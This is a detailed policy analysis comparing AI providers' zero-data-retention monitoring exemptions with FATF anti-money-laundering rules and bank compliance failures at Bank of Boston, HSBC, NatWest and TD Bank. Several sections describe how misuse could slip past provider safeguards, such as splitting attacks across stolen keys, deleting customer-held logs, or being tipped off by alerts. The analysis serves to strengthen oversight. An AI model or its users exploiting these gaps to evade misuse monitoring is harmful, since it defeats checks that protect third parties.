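The entry on Anthropic's retention comes from The Stack, which reported in September that customers would store the data under their own retention policies. If that means a customer can delete everything after two days, the software cannot connect events two weeks apart. OpenAI's ban on early deletion looks safer, even though OpenAI records less.

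Under either system, some software has to read the records to analyse them, and the customer has to trust that software. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's Private Stack team, discusses technologies that could reduce the trust required. One is confidential computing, which processes data in a sealed part of a chip that the machine's operator cannot look into. Another is remote attestation, a cryptographic proof of which software is running there. Tetali lists software updates among the remaining challenges. An attestation covers only one version of a program, but a provider has to keep changing its detection software as attackers adapt. Each time, the customer must either examine the new version or trust it without checking.

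### When the customer is the misuser

If a stranger steals a law firm's API key, the firm may well investigate better than the provider could, because only the firm knows what its lawyers normally do.

Customer-held monitoring works less well against an insider. If a junior employee misuses the firm's account, an alert to the security team should expose them. But the culprit might be on the security team or manage the storage that holds the records. A large bank can guard against this by dividing those jobs among people who check one another's work. In a firm of four lawyers, the person who set up the AI account may be the only one who receives its alerts.

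If the customer as a whole is dishonest, the alert goes to the people it concerns. Under Anthropic's arrangement, they might learn only that they have been noticed. OpenAI is in a stronger position because it learns the alert's category and severity and can suspend the account. But it would have only those two facts and whatever records the customer chose to share in its defence. A legitimate security company and a criminal group posing as one could trigger identical alerts and give equally plausible explanations.

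In 2025 Microsoft had to deal with a customer whose content it could not examine, in a case that involved ordinary cloud services as well as AI. That August The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a vast scale. Microsoft had announced in May that a review had found no evidence of its technology being used to target or harm people in Gaza. After the August report it opened another review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

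Microsoft's investigators did not access the customer's content because of the company's privacy commitments to customers. They reviewed Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements and internal messages, and found support for parts of The Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of those commitments.

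Those commitments protect Azure customers generally, so this was not a monitoring exemption of the kind AI providers grant, but it is the closest real example of what happens when a provider cannot look at what a customer is doing. Microsoft knew who the customer was, but that didn't help it discover what the customer was storing. Once the press had told it what to look for, records of storage and service use were enough for it to act, and a provider still has this sort of usage data under ZDR. Microsoft had no reason to look until people with inside knowledge talked to journalists, and a provider can't count on that happening when an obscure company misuses a model. The delay also mattered. The Guardian reported that the unit appeared to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, weeks before Microsoft withdrew the services.

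### Ignored alerts and missing records

An honest customer can also fail by not reading its alerts. Help Net Security notes that the customer is now responsible for staffing the alert queue. If nine alerts in ten are false, as in the example above, staff will learn to expect false alarms, and a busy team may start closing cases without much thought. Large banks already employ people to review such alerts, but a small clinic that qualified for an exemption because of its duty to patients probably doesn't.

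Anthropic's announcement sets no deadline for responding to a flag and describes no duty to report what the customer found. Some customers evidently like this arrangement, and one quoted in the announcement welcomed having "control of what's done after something that might exceed a safeguard is detected". A hospital handling its own data breach could reasonably want that control. But when the possible victims are strangers outside the company, the customer has much less reason to act quickly, and admitting the problem may be embarrassing or expensive.

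The customer can also withhold records, because it controls the storage and can cut off access or delete files, whatever the contract requires. OpenAI should be able to detect this by checking whether the records listed in its index still exist. If one were missing, OpenAI would know that the customer had broken the rules and could end the exemption, but that would not recover the evidence. The customer could not destroy logs kept on the provider's own servers.

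CBINEWS reports Gogia's view that Private Safety Processing detects misuse while protecting privacy, but is not a forensic record, and that OpenAI doesn't present it as one. In Gogia's account, ZDR shifts the burden of gathering evidence to the customer. Convective warns customers that they will now hold up to 30 days of encrypted AI interactions, which their own access controls and retention policies must cover. A law firm that chose ZDR so that no record would exist therefore ends up holding one. The firm is still better off than if the provider held the record, because it can claim privilege over its own files when somebody demands them.

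### Misuse that crosses customers

Suppose a thief steals keys from three companies and uses each for a third of the work. Each company's storage then holds one part of the pattern, under separate keys. No company can see the other two parts, and only the provider could put all three together.

OpenAI and Anthropic both name coordination across accounts as a reason for building their systems. Neither company explains in its announcement whether the software can compare different customers' accounts or only those within one organisation. Software could compare different customers' accounts without moving any text, for example by producing a short coded summary of each suspicious interaction and comparing the summaries centrally. But a bank that insists on keeping its data separate may object to that too, because a summary detailed enough to match two halves of an attack could also reveal something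 about the bank's business.

Selling a model through several cloud companies further divides the evidence of misuse. If Amazon runs the safeguards for Claude on Bedrock and Google runs them on its own platform, someone who misuses Claude through accounts on both leaves part of the evidence with each company. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule has much the same weakness, because data from those platforms also stays with the cloud company. Customer-held storage makes the problem somewhat worse.

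### The evidence so far

The published evidence for the problem is better than the evidence for the solution. The cases Anthropic has reported show that attackers spread their work across multiple requests, but not how many attacks a provider misses under ZDR. That number would be hard to produce because missed attacks leave no record.

Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate or false-alarm rate for its replacement system, or compares it with logs that the provider holds. OpenAI promised a technical white paper, and its documentation now refers customers to one for details of Private Retention. CBINEWS reports that Gogia considers the architecture entirely workable and sees verification as the hard part. Both systems are very new, so outsiders have had little time to test them.

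The endorsements in Anthropic's announcement come mostly from companies that helped design the system, and they praise how it handles their data. Help Net Security quotes the chief information security officer of Wells Fargo: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." That is good evidence that the system meets a bank's need for confidentiality, but a bank is poorly placed to judge whether the system would catch a criminal at another company.

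The privacy protections make it harder to improve detection. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't use the stored information to train its classifiers, and that neither its staff nor the cloud company's can read the conversations. If the software misses an attack on a customer's account, Anthropic may never find out, and it can't study the conversation unless the customer hands it over. Anthropic and OpenAI could still measure detection by running simulated misuse through their own test accounts, where they are free to read the traffic. Neither company's announcement mentions having done this.

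## What do the FATF rules on risk allow and forbid?

Like AI providers, banks can't count the crimes they miss. The rules of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) therefore depend on risk assessments that countries and banks make in advance. Recommendation 1 sets out the risk-based approach in general terms, and Recommendation 10 applies it to customer due diligence (CDD). Most of the detail is in their interpretive notes.

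### Four levels of scrutiny

In ordinary CDD, a bank verifies the customer's identity from an independent source, finds out who ultimately owns or controls a corporate customer, learns what the account is for, and checks payments against this information for as long as the relationship lasts. How much work each task takes depends on the risk.

| Level | When it applies | What changes |
|---|---|---|
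| Enhanced measures | Higher risk | The bank asks more about the customer and the source of the money, seeks senior managers' approval and monitors more closely |
| Standard measures | No sign of higher or lower risk | The bank performs all four tasks in full |
| Simplified measures | Lower risk | The bank still performs CDD, but may verify identity later, update its records less often or monitor less closely |
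| Exemption | Low risk, in limited and justified circumstances | The country does not apply certain requirements to a type of institution or activity |

FATF allows simplified measures for "lower" risk and exemptions for "low" risk. "Lower" compares a customer with the ordinary one, while "low" describes the total amount of risk. A hospital may well be a lower-risk AI customer than an anonymous start-up, but its risk may still not be low if it uses a model that could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack.

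The two levels also involve different decision-makers. Where national law permits simplified measures, a bank can choose them for a particular customer. Only a country can grant an exemption, and it must cover a type of institution or activity, so a bank can't exempt a client, however well it knows them. Countries may also exempt businesses that carry out a financial activity only occasionally or on a very small scale, such as a hotel that changes a little currency for its guests, but not if the activity is transferring money. AI providers, by contrast, mostly approve exemptions for named customers.

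The notes to Recommendation 10 give examples of customers and products that may carry lower risk. The customers include public bodies, companies whose stock exchange listing obliges them to disclose their owners, and banks that a supervisor already oversees effectively. The products include small life insurance policies and basic accounts with limited functions. In each case, either an outsider already watches the customer or the product limits what the customer can do with it.

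The examples are not exhaustive, but they include neither the customer's value to the bank nor the length of the relationship. The notes list private banking, the personal service that banks offer their richest clients, as a sign of potentially higher risk. Microsoft's first test for reduced monitoring, by contrast, is whether the customer has an account team. Large AI customers may be safer than small ones, but a bank could not conclude that from account size alone.

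### The February 2025 changes

The FATF loosened these rules in 2025, after deciding that banks and governments were using the lighter levels too little. Its *Public Consultation on AML/CFT and Financial Inclusion* (2024) had set out the proposed changes. AML/CFT stands for "anti-money laundering and countering the financing of terrorism". The consultation was part of the FATF's work on the unintended consequences of its rules, and it drew more than 140 responses.

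| Earlier wording | Wording since February 2025 |
|---|---|
| Measures "commensurate" with risk | Measures "proportionate" to risk |
| Countries "may decide to allow" simplified measures where risk is lower | Countries "should allow and encourage" them |
| Exemptions need a "proven" low risk | Exemptions need an "assessed" low risk |

FATF replaced "commensurate" with "proportionate", which means nearly the same thing in ordinary English, to match the vocabulary of people who work on financial inclusion (access to banking for those who lack it). It also added a definition, under which a proportionate measure "appropriately corresponds to the level of identified risk and effectively mitigates the risks". Because of the last part of the definition, a bank cannot defend a light check merely by saying that the customer seems safe. It must also show that the check works.

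The change from "may" to "should" matters more, because the FATF treats "should" as "must" when it assesses a country. Previously, a government could comply without offering its banks any simplified option. Banks must now consider varying their measures according to the type and level of risk.

The earlier text of the FATF's *Recommendation 1* allowed exemptions only for a "proven low risk", in "strictly limited and justified circumstances". Low risk is hard to prove, because a lack of known crimes may mean only that crimes went undetected. The new wording requires an assessment, which a government can carry out and an outsider can check. That is easier to satisfy, but it makes the exemption depend on the quality of the assessment, and the FATF itself complains that many exemptions rest on cursory ones.

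That complaint applies at least as well to AI. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic may assess applicants carefully, but they publish no assessments that an outsider could examine. A provider that said "we looked at this type of customer and found a low rate of misuse" would come closer to the FATF's standard if it also explained how it would have detected the misuse. Figures from customers who already had zero data retention (ZDR) would be weak evidence because the provider had less chance of detecting misuse by them.

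The FATF made the changes mainly to reduce financial exclusion. About 1.4 billion people have no bank account, and the FATF hoped that clearer permission would give banks the confidence to use simplified measures. Its president at the time, Elisa de Anda Madrazo, said of people without access, "In the majority of cases, these people are not higher risk". She said cost and missing documents keep them out. When it published new guidance in June 2025, the FATF also argued that bringing people into the formal system helps prevent crime by shrinking the cash economy, where criminals can hide their business.

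The FATF relaxed its rules in 2025 largely to help people with few documents and little money, while AI exemptions mostly help organisations that have lawyers, contracts and sales contacts. Confidentiality is still a good reason for an exemption, but the FATF's changes do not show that regulators are more willing to trust large customers.

Two less prominent changes are also relevant to AI. Supervisors must now take account of what a bank has done to reduce its risks, so that they don't push it into excessive caution. AI providers have no supervisor to tell them when they have refused a blameless clinic without reason. The FATF also now treats dealing with customers without meeting them in person as an example of potentially higher risk only if the bank has not taken suitable precautions. By contrast, under Google's terms for most of its own models, a customer who accepts the standard contract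 online has no published route to an exemption, however well it protects its account.

The June 2025 guidance gives examples of finer distinctions. The Dutch Association of Banks published a shared baseline that describes low-, neutral- and high-risk scenarios and how a bank should approach each. In Sweden, the bankers' association and the Migration Agency designed an online process in which the agency confirms an asylum seeker's identity for a bank. The Swedish banks still check identity, but use the agency as a reliable source when someone lacks the usual papers.

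### Reduced monitoring and its limits

FATF rules allow a bank to monitor some customers less. The notes to Recommendation 10 describe this as reducing the degree of monitoring, based on a reasonable monetary threshold. For example, staff might examine an ordinary customer's transfers above €500 but a pensioner's only above €2,000 (both figures are invented).

The bank still records the smaller transfers. Under Recommendation 11, it must keep transaction records for at least five years. A lighter regime can reduce the information the bank collects, but the notes to Recommendation 1 require it to keep whatever it does collect. If the pensioner's account later turns out to belong to a fraud ring, investigators can review payments that nobody examined at the time.

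A bank that misjudges a customer can partly correct the mistake using its files. Under zero data retention (ZDR), an AI provider can't do this because it doesn't keep the text of a request after processing it. Restoring normal monitoring covers only what the customer does next. By the FATF's standard, this lack of records is the most unusual feature of an AI exemption. Customer-held monitoring could make some correction possible, as long as the customer keeps the records.

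A bank must also stop using simplified measures as soon as it suspects money laundering or terrorist financing. Microsoft and OpenAI have comparable powers to reinstate human review. But a bank using simplified measures still knows the amount and destination of every payment, which can give it grounds for suspicion. A provider that doesn't store text has little beyond classifier results and usage statistics, so the same rule would probably take effect later or not at all.

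The FATF also expects banks to keep their assessments current. A customer rated as a small bakery may start sending large sums abroad, and its rating should then change. For AI customers, a new model can raise the risk even if the customer does nothing differently. An exemption that made sense for a model that could barely write working code may be a poor idea for one that can break into a company network. OpenAI can withdraw an exemption for a single model, which addresses this problem in principle. The published terms give much more detail on when a provider may withdraw an exemption than on any routine reassessment of the customer.

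The passage most relevant to AI is in the notes to Recommendation 10. It says that a customer who presents a lower risk for identification does not automatically present a lower risk for everything else, particularly the ongoing monitoring of transactions. A bank can be certain of a customer's identity without knowing what the customer will do next month, and vetting for an AI exemption also mostly establishes identity.

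### Weaker identification, tighter limits

Countries have used simplified measures to create tiers of bank account, which let customers do more as the bank learns more about them. Under India's anti-money-laundering rules, for example, someone without official identity papers can open a "small account" with a photograph and a signature or thumbprint, in front of a bank officer. The account can hold at most 50,000 rupees (less than $600) and receive at most 100,000 rupees a year, and at most 10,000 rupees can leave it in a month.

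A branch can offer the account only if it can check that the customer stays within those limits. The account lasts 12 months, and can run for another 12 if the customer shows that they have applied for official papers. It can't receive money from abroad until the bank has fully identified the customer. The bank must also fully identify the customer if it suspects a crime.

The limits provide much of the protection that an identity check otherwise would. To pass 10 million rupees through such accounts in a year, a launderer would need at least 100 of them. A different person would have to appear before a bank officer to open each one, and 100 accounts that all reached the limit would form a pattern worth investigating.

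Singapore applies similar restrictions to customers who are a known risk. According to FATF, the country's monetary authority works with retail banks to offer limited-purpose accounts to people such as those who have committed serious financial crimes in the past. The accounts meet basic needs, and the banks monitor them more closely than usual. Banks must document their risk assessments and have a process for reviewing rejections and closures.

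| | Low-tier bank account | AI monitoring exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Often lighter than usual | Often heavier than usual |
| What the customer can do | Less than an ordinary customer | Usually as much as an ordinary customer |
| Monitoring | Normal, or closer than usual | Less than usual |
| Provider's records | Kept for years | Missing, or outside the reach of its staff |

An AI exemption therefore makes the opposite trade. The provider learns more about who the customer is and less about what the customer does, and the customer's access to the model is usually no narrower. Adding the chance of misuse to the earlier formula for harm shows how much the vetting would have to achieve:

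expected harm = chance of misuse × harm per day × days before anyone notices.

An Indian small account may be more likely to be misused than an ordinary one, but its limits reduce the harm misuse can do each day, and monitoring shortens the time before misuse is detected. Vetting an AI customer makes misuse less likely, but exempting that customer from monitoring leaves the harm per day unchanged and lengthens the time before misuse is detected.

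Suppose that each year 2 in every 1,000 customers misuse their own accounts and another 2 in every 1,000 have a key stolen. Vetting that kept out every dishonest customer would remove only the first group, halving the chance of misuse. If the exemption increased the average delay from five days to 15, expected harm would rise by half (0.5 × 3 = 1.5). With an average delay of ten days, expected harm would be unchanged.

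The figures are invented, and thieves may do more or less harm than dishonest customers. But the calculation shows that even perfect vetting of a customer's honesty can't justify an unlimited loss of visibility. A provider could reduce the chance of theft by examining how applicants protect their keys. It could also limit what exempt customers can do, for instance by offering them only a weaker model or a narrow application.

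Tiered bank accounts combine lighter identity checks with closer monitoring. AI exemptions do the reverse, which isn't necessarily a mistake, because the customers have different needs. Tiered accounts serve people who lack identity papers and don't much mind the bank recording their payments. A law firm has plenty of papers but minds very much if an outsider reads its files, so a lighter identity check with closer monitoring would be useless to it. The FATF also doesn't treat reduced monitoring as wrong in itself. The banking comparison supports the narrower conclusion that whoever removes one control should keep or strengthen another that deals with the same danger.

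### How the FATF treats confidentiality

Under the FATF's Recommendation 9, countries must ensure that bank secrecy laws do not prevent banks from carrying out the FATF standards. A customer's wish for privacy does not justify lighter checks, even if the law generally protects it.

The FATF gives lawyers more leeway. Under its standards, they must carry out CDD and report suspicions when they handle certain transactions for clients, such as buying property or managing money. But they need not report what they learned under legal privilege or professional secrecy. Each country decides how far that protection extends, though it normally covers what a lawyer learns while advising on a client's legal position or representing the client in court.

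The protection therefore depends on how the lawyer obtained the information, so a lawyer buying a warehouse for a client can't rely on it for all the information the office receives. An AI exemption could work similarly if a law firm used OpenAI's project-level settings to apply zero data retention only to its litigation files. This is more precise than exempting the whole firm, though someone there would have to put each matter in the right project.

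Recommendation 17, which covers the tasks a bank can leave to another institution, is relevant to customer-held monitoring. A bank may rely on another regulated institution to identify a customer, find its owners and establish the purpose of the relationship. The bank may not rely on that institution for ongoing monitoring of the customer's activity, and it remains responsible for all of this work. It can outsource monitoring software or staff, but they work under its control.

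The systems that OpenAI and Anthropic began to introduce in 2026 meet part of this standard, because the customer doesn't run the detection software, the part of monitoring it could most easily weaken. But the customer does run the investigation. A bank would fall well short of Recommendation 10 if it let customers investigate their own suspicious payments without requiring them to tell the bank what they found.

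### Telling the customer about an alert

Banks report suspicious activity to a financial intelligence unit, an agency that collects reports from many institutions. Under Recommendation 21, countries must ban banks from telling the customer about a report, which is called "tipping-off". Countries must also protect banks and their staff from liability when they report in good faith, even if no crime took place.

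The FATF is concerned that a customer who learns of a report could obstruct the investigation by emptying the account, shredding invoices or warning partners. It therefore lets a bank set aside some of its other duties. If a bank already suspects a customer and believes that asking more questions would alert them, it can skip the questions and file the report.

The ban is narrow enough that banks still routinely call customers to ask about odd payments. If someone has stolen a customer's card, the bank tells the customer as soon as it can. What a bank tells a customer depends largely on whether it thinks the customer is the victim or the culprit.

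OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to distinguish dishonest owners from theft victims when they send alerts to customers, so both get the same prompt notice. Software often can't distinguish the two cases, because a thief and a dishonest owner may type the same words. It would help if someone at the provider investigated before the alert went out, but the exemption is meant to spare customers that kind of outside inspection.

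OpenAI's arrangement is somewhat closer to banking practice because OpenAI can suspend the account without waiting for the customer's explanation. However, the customer already has the full alert by then.

Copying the ban on tipping off customers would help AI providers less than the ban helps banks. A bank's silence is useful because the financial intelligence unit can act on the bank's report and combine it with reports from other banks. No comparable body receives reports of most AI misuse, apart from child sexual abuse material, which US providers must report. A provider that kept quiet about an alert might have nobody to tell except the police, and an honest firm whose account had been broken into would keep paying for the intruder's requests.

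An agency that could combine alerts would also help detect an attack that a thief splits across keys stolen from three companies. Combining alerts seems more valuable to AI than the secrecy that surrounds it in banking, although providers would have to send the agency information that customers obtained their exemptions to protect.

### Three imaginary customers

Suppose a hospital, a penetration-testing firm and a reseller all apply for zero data retention on a powerful model. All three are solvent, have signed contracts and can prove who they are.

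The hospital wants to summarise patient records. Its software sends the model about 2,000 records a day and gets back summaries of roughly 300 words. Staff can't type in their own questions. This is the strongest of the three cases, mainly because the activity is so narrow. The provider knows what normal use looks like, so it can spot some departures, such as 9,000-word answers at midnight, from usage statistics without reading the records or summaries.

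Under the FATF's approach, the hospital would have a good case for simplified measures. The provider could stop storing the text but keep its real-time classifiers, usage statistics and a count of flagged requests. It could also restrict the key to the hospital's network and cap the length of each answer, which would work somewhat like the Indian limits. A thief could still request something dangerous that fits in a 300-word answer, so the restrictions would reduce the risk without eliminating it.

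The exemption would cover only the summarising tool. If the same hospital had a virology laboratory whose researchers wanted to question the model freely, the provider would have to assess that use separately. The duty to patients might be just as strict there, but the possible harm would be much greater and normal use would be much harder to describe.

The penetration-testing firm breaks into clients' computer systems, with their permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. It has a strong reason to want privacy, because its prompts describe how to get into its clients' networks, and an attacker could use a log of them. Its staff may also be more careful with keys than the hospital's. But its ordinary work looks like an attack, so classifiers will raise many false alarms, and a thief who took over the account would be hard to tell from the firm's own testers.

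Banks also have legitimate customers like this, such as shops that take most of their income in cash. The FATF calls for enhanced measures, which a bank can apply while keeping the customer. Similarly, the provider could ask for written permission from the owner of each system the firm plans to test, along with dates and network addresses, and then compare the firm's activity with those details. That requires some access to content, so full ZDR would be a poor fit. Customer-held records might work if the provider received enough of a signal to suspend the account and the firm agreed to produce evidence when asked.

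The reseller's app, which is built on the model, has 50,000 users who signed up with only an email address. The provider knows the reseller well but knows nothing about the users. In banking terms, it has identified the account holder but not the people whose business passes through the account. It can't assess the users' risk, so it has no basis for treating that risk as lower, let alone for assessing it as low.

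A similar problem arises when one bank handles payments for a second bank's customers. The FATF asks the first bank to assess the second bank's controls, but not to repeat the CDD on each customer. If those customers can use the first bank's accounts directly, it should also be satisfied that the second bank has done CDD on them and can supply the information on request. By the same reasoning, a reseller would have a better claim to lighter monitoring if it identified its users, monitored them and could answer questions about any of them. However, a supervisor inspects the second bank, while the provider would usually have to check the reseller's controls itself. Until it had done so, it couldn't justify anything lighter than standard monitoring, however large the reseller's contract.

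## What went wrong when banks relaxed checks on trusted customers?

The FATF lets banks check some customers less closely when someone has assessed the risk as lower. In four US and British cases, that assessment was wrong or nobody had made one. Bank of Boston, NatWest and TD Bank pleaded guilty, while HSBC admitted the facts and avoided a trial.

### Bank of Boston's exempt list

Since the 1970s, US law has required banks to report large cash transactions, generally those above $10,000, to the government. Some honest businesses, such as supermarkets, handle that much cash all the time, so banks could decide for themselves which of these regular customers to put on an exempt list, and stop reporting their deposits.

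At the First National Bank of Boston, a branch manager put relatives of Gennaro Angiulo, whom law enforcement officials considered the head of New England's most powerful organised crime network, on the list of customers exempt from cash reporting. The relatives deposited $7.3 million in cash over four years, and the Treasury received no reports. The bank's chairman told a Senate hearing in March 1985 that this was "an honest mistake", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senators Assail ‘Abysmal’ Enforcement of U.S. Laws Against Cash-Laundering*.

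The bank acknowledged the deposits in February 1985, shortly before Angiulo's trial for racketeering. In 1982, bank examiners in Massachusetts had ignored warnings from others in the Treasury about money-laundering violations, and the head of their agency told the senators that he could not explain why. A 1985 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, may explain part of this. *Federal Regulatory Agencies' Efforts To Ensure Bank Secrecy Act Compliance* found that bank regulators generally gave this law a low priority and had no detailed procedures for checking compliance.

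Bank of Boston paid a $500,000 fine, which the Los Angeles Times' *Capitol Hill Probers Still Zero in on Bank of Boston* described as a record. But the bank had pleaded guilty to failing to report $1.2 billion in cash transactions with nine foreign banks, so the fine was not for misusing the exempt list.

The case had a larger effect on other banks. Auditors at many of them rechecked their books, and several major banks then admitted breaking the reporting rules, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Bank of Boston reassures shareholders*. A year later, a second Boston bank, Provident Institution for Savings, pleaded guilty to not reporting large cash transactions, some of them involving Angiulo, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Boston bank admitted currency violations* (1986). Banks across the country filed 68,218 cash reports in January 1985. About a year later they were filing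 more than 270,000 a month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Banks quadrupled their reports of cash transfers* (1986). Banks should presumably have been filing many of the additional reports all along. Others may have come from nervous banks that stopped exempting honest supermarkets, but the totals don't separate the two.

### HSBC's low-risk countries

HSBC Bank USA rated its customers mainly by the country they were in, using four risk levels that rose from "standard" to "medium", "cautionary" and "high". From 2006 to 2009, its monitoring software skipped wire transfers from customers in standard and medium countries, unless the bank had rated the individual customer as high risk. According to the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2012), which HSBC accepted as true, the bank processed more than $300 trillion in wire transfers over those four years, and the software skipped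 more than $200 trillion of that.

HSBC Bank USA rated Mexico as standard risk until May 2009, although its compliance officers knew that the US State Department had designated the country a "jurisdiction of primary concern" for money laundering by March 2000. Because of the rating, the bank's monitoring software skipped more than 316,000 transfers from HSBC Mexico, a sister bank, worth over $670 billion in total.

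HSBC Bank USA also relaxed checks on other members of its corporate group. US law requires a bank to investigate the foreign banks that hold accounts with it, even when they share a parent company, but HSBC Bank USA had a written policy of not investigating its affiliates. In July 2006 it stopped its monthly checks on the dollar banknotes it bought from them. A few weeks earlier, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) had warned that criminals were smuggling drug cash into Mexico and returning it through financial institutions. From July 2006 to the end of 2008, HSBC Bank USA bought over $9.4 billion in banknotes from HSBC Mexico. The parent company knew that HSBC Mexico had serious weaknesses in its controls but did not tell the American bank.

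The monitoring was weak partly because the bank wanted to save money. In 2007 senior executives froze compliance staffing to improve the bank's return on equity. By March 2008 four employees were reviewing 13,000 to 15,000 alerts a month, which gave them about three minutes for each. Whatever the original reason for Mexico's rating, raising it would have given those employees many more alerts to review.

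Drug traffickers laundered at least $881 million through HSBC Bank USA and did little to hide it. According to *Assistant Attorney General Lanny Breuer Speaks at HSBC Press Conference*, cash arrived at HSBC Mexico's branches in boxes that exactly fitted the tellers' windows. Federal investigators in New York, working with local police, began to identify the accounts involved in 2008.

In December 2012 HSBC agreed to forfeit $1.256 billion and pay $665 million in civil penalties. The agreement suspended the criminal charges while the bank kept to its terms. The Department of Justice's *HSBC Holdings Plc. and HSBC Bank USA N.A. Admit to Anti-Money Laundering* shows that the settlement also covered payments the bank processed for customers in countries under US sanctions, such as Iran, so only part of the total of about $1.9 billion was for the monitoring failures.

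The known drug money equals about 0.13% of the $670 billion in unmonitored transfers, but this comparison is rough because some of the drug money may have travelled as banknotes and investigators may not have found all of it. Still, most of the money from HSBC Mexico was probably legitimate, and a low-risk rating can be right about nearly every customer in a class and still let in a drug cartel. Google also exempts a large group of customers based on a single fact, that they have a master agreement, although a contract does at least identify each customer.

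### NatWest's gold dealer

NatWest assessed the customer that got it into trouble. In 2011 Fowler Oldfield, a small British gold dealer, applied for an account, and the bank turned it down as too risky. The relationship manager, the bank employee who dealt with the company, applied again with more information. NatWest then accepted Fowler Oldfield with a high-risk rating, on the understanding that the company would turn over about £15 million a year and that the bank would handle no cash for it. The manager was supposed to review the account after six months, but no document shows that this happened.

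The sentencing remarks in *Regina (The Financial Conduct Authority) -v- National Westminster Bank Plc* (Cockerill, 2021) describe how the checks weakened. In 2013 NatWest re-rated a large group of business customers in bulk, mostly using information already in its systems. Around the same time, Fowler Oldfield's entry changed from "precious metals" to "wholesale of metals and metal ores". On 7 December 2013 its rating fell from high to low. Nobody had reviewed the account and decided it was safe, and NatWest could never say for certain how the change happened.

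Fowler Oldfield had begun to deposit large amounts of cash the month before its risk rating was lowered. It deposited £148,760 in November 2013 and £2.35 million in June 2014, and at its peak it deposited up to £1.8 million in a day. Over about five years it deposited some £365 million, roughly five times what the forecast implied, and about £264 million of that was cash. The manager raised the rating to medium in April 2014, but it did not return to high until March 2016.

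Even a correct high-risk rating would not have triggered closer automatic monitoring, because NatWest's software had no special rules for high-risk customers until March 2016. The software also misclassified cash paid in at the bank's cash centres as cheques. The correct rating should have led to yearly reviews, but NatWest missed the one due in 2012, when the rating was still right.

Employees noticed warning signs that the software missed. Some of the cash arrived in black bin bags that tore under its weight. Staff at one cash centre reported a musty smell, which suggested long storage, and a surprising number of Scottish banknotes for a business so far from the border. Between November 2013 and June 2016, staff filed 11 internal reports and the software raised 10 alerts. The investigators who handled them were inexperienced and under pressure to close each case within 30 days. For much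 of the period they could not see the relationship manager's notes, yet they accepted his assurances. When investigators closed an alert, the software also began to class similar activity as normal, which made further alerts less likely.

NatWest had sent the authorities no suspicious activity reports about Fowler Oldfield itself before West Yorkshire Police told the bank about their investigation in June 2016. In 2021 it pleaded guilty and became the first bank convicted under the UK's 2007 money laundering regulations. To set the fine, Cockerill started with the £288 million that Fowler Oldfield had paid in during the period of the offences. She reduced it by 40% because the bank had failed to monitor the money rather than laundered it, then doubled the result to reflect the bank's culpability. She added 15% for punishment and deterrence, and took off a third for the guilty plea. The fine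 came to £264.8 million, and NatWest also paid £460,000 in confiscation and £4.3 million in costs.

### TD Bank's unmonitored payments

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, relaxed its checks for certain types of payment, regardless of the customer. From about 2011, its monitoring software excluded most cheques, all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house (the network that carries wages and bills between US banks) and transfers between accounts within the bank. According to the Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which TD admitted in its 2024 guilty plea, between January 2018 and April 2024 this excluded 92% of transactions, worth $18.3 trillion, or 74% of the total value.

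The figures imply that the average unmonitored transaction was worth about $1,250 and the average monitored one about $5,000. TD was therefore at least monitoring the larger payments, which is a reasonable way to save effort. But it never systematically reviewed its decisions about what to leave unmonitored, which dated back to 2008. In 2012, TD raised its risk rating for clearing-house transfers to medium, largely because it wasn't monitoring them. Employees then proposed monitoring them, but an executive refused. Another employee tried again in 2019 and 2020, without success.

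TD's executives expected every department to keep its budget flat from year to year, a policy the bank called the "flat cost paradigm". TD spent less on its US anti-money-laundering work in the 2021 financial year than in 2018, although profits at the US bank rose by about 26%. It made few changes to its monitoring rules, and most of those were meant to reduce the number of alerts and so the cost of reviewing them.

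Even the monitoring TD added could be useless. In 2020, the bank began screening payments through Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, with rules it had written for wire transfers. Those rules flagged roughly $10,000 moving within five days, but TD's personal customers could send no more than $10,000 through Zelle in 30 days, so almost no Zelle activity could set off an alert.

Three criminal networks moved about $671 million through TD. The largest, run by Da Ying Sze, moved about $474 million through accounts in other people's names. Sze gave bank employees more than $57,000 in gift cards so they would keep processing his transactions. In February 2021, an employee who had seen the network buy over $1 million in bank cheques with cash in one day asked a colleague how it could not be money laundering, and the colleague replied that it "100% is".

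The $18.3 trillion is the value of all the transactions TD failed to monitor, including a great deal of ordinary business. That gap did not let in all of the criminal money, much of which entered as cash. TD had switched off its rules for large business cash deposits in about 2011, meaning to test them and switch them back on, but did so only in late 2022. A second network, which posed as a jewellery business, deposited $122 million in cash into one account without setting off any automatic alerts. The old rules would have produced about 161. The network then moved about $120 million to its other TD accounts through internal transfers, which the software ignored.

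Law enforcement told TD about the jewellery network in April 2022, and in October 2023 arrested a TD employee who had been opening accounts for launderers. TD eventually reported some of Sze's transactions, but without naming him. TD took nearly four months on average to close a suspicious customer's account, and customers it had already decided to drop moved another $5.16 billion in the meantime.

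TD agreed to pay the Department of Justice a $1.43 billion fine and forfeit $452 million, and FinCEN imposed a $1.3 billion penalty. ABA Banking Journal (2024) lists two further penalties from bank regulators, but these count towards those amounts, so the total was about $3 billion. FinCEN also required an independent consultant to search TD's past transactions for suspicious activity that the bank should have reported. The consultant can do this because TD kept records even of payments it never monitored.

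### Weak checks and low limits

Monzo, an app-based British bank, made its mistakes when it opened accounts. In July 2025 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority fined it £21.1 million for weak controls against financial crime. Monzo had accepted customers who gave Buckingham Palace or 10 Downing Street as their home address. In August 2020 the regulator restricted it from taking on high-risk customers, but Monzo signed up more than 34,000 of them over the next two years. Its customer base grew from about 600,000 in 2018 to over 5.8 million in 2022.

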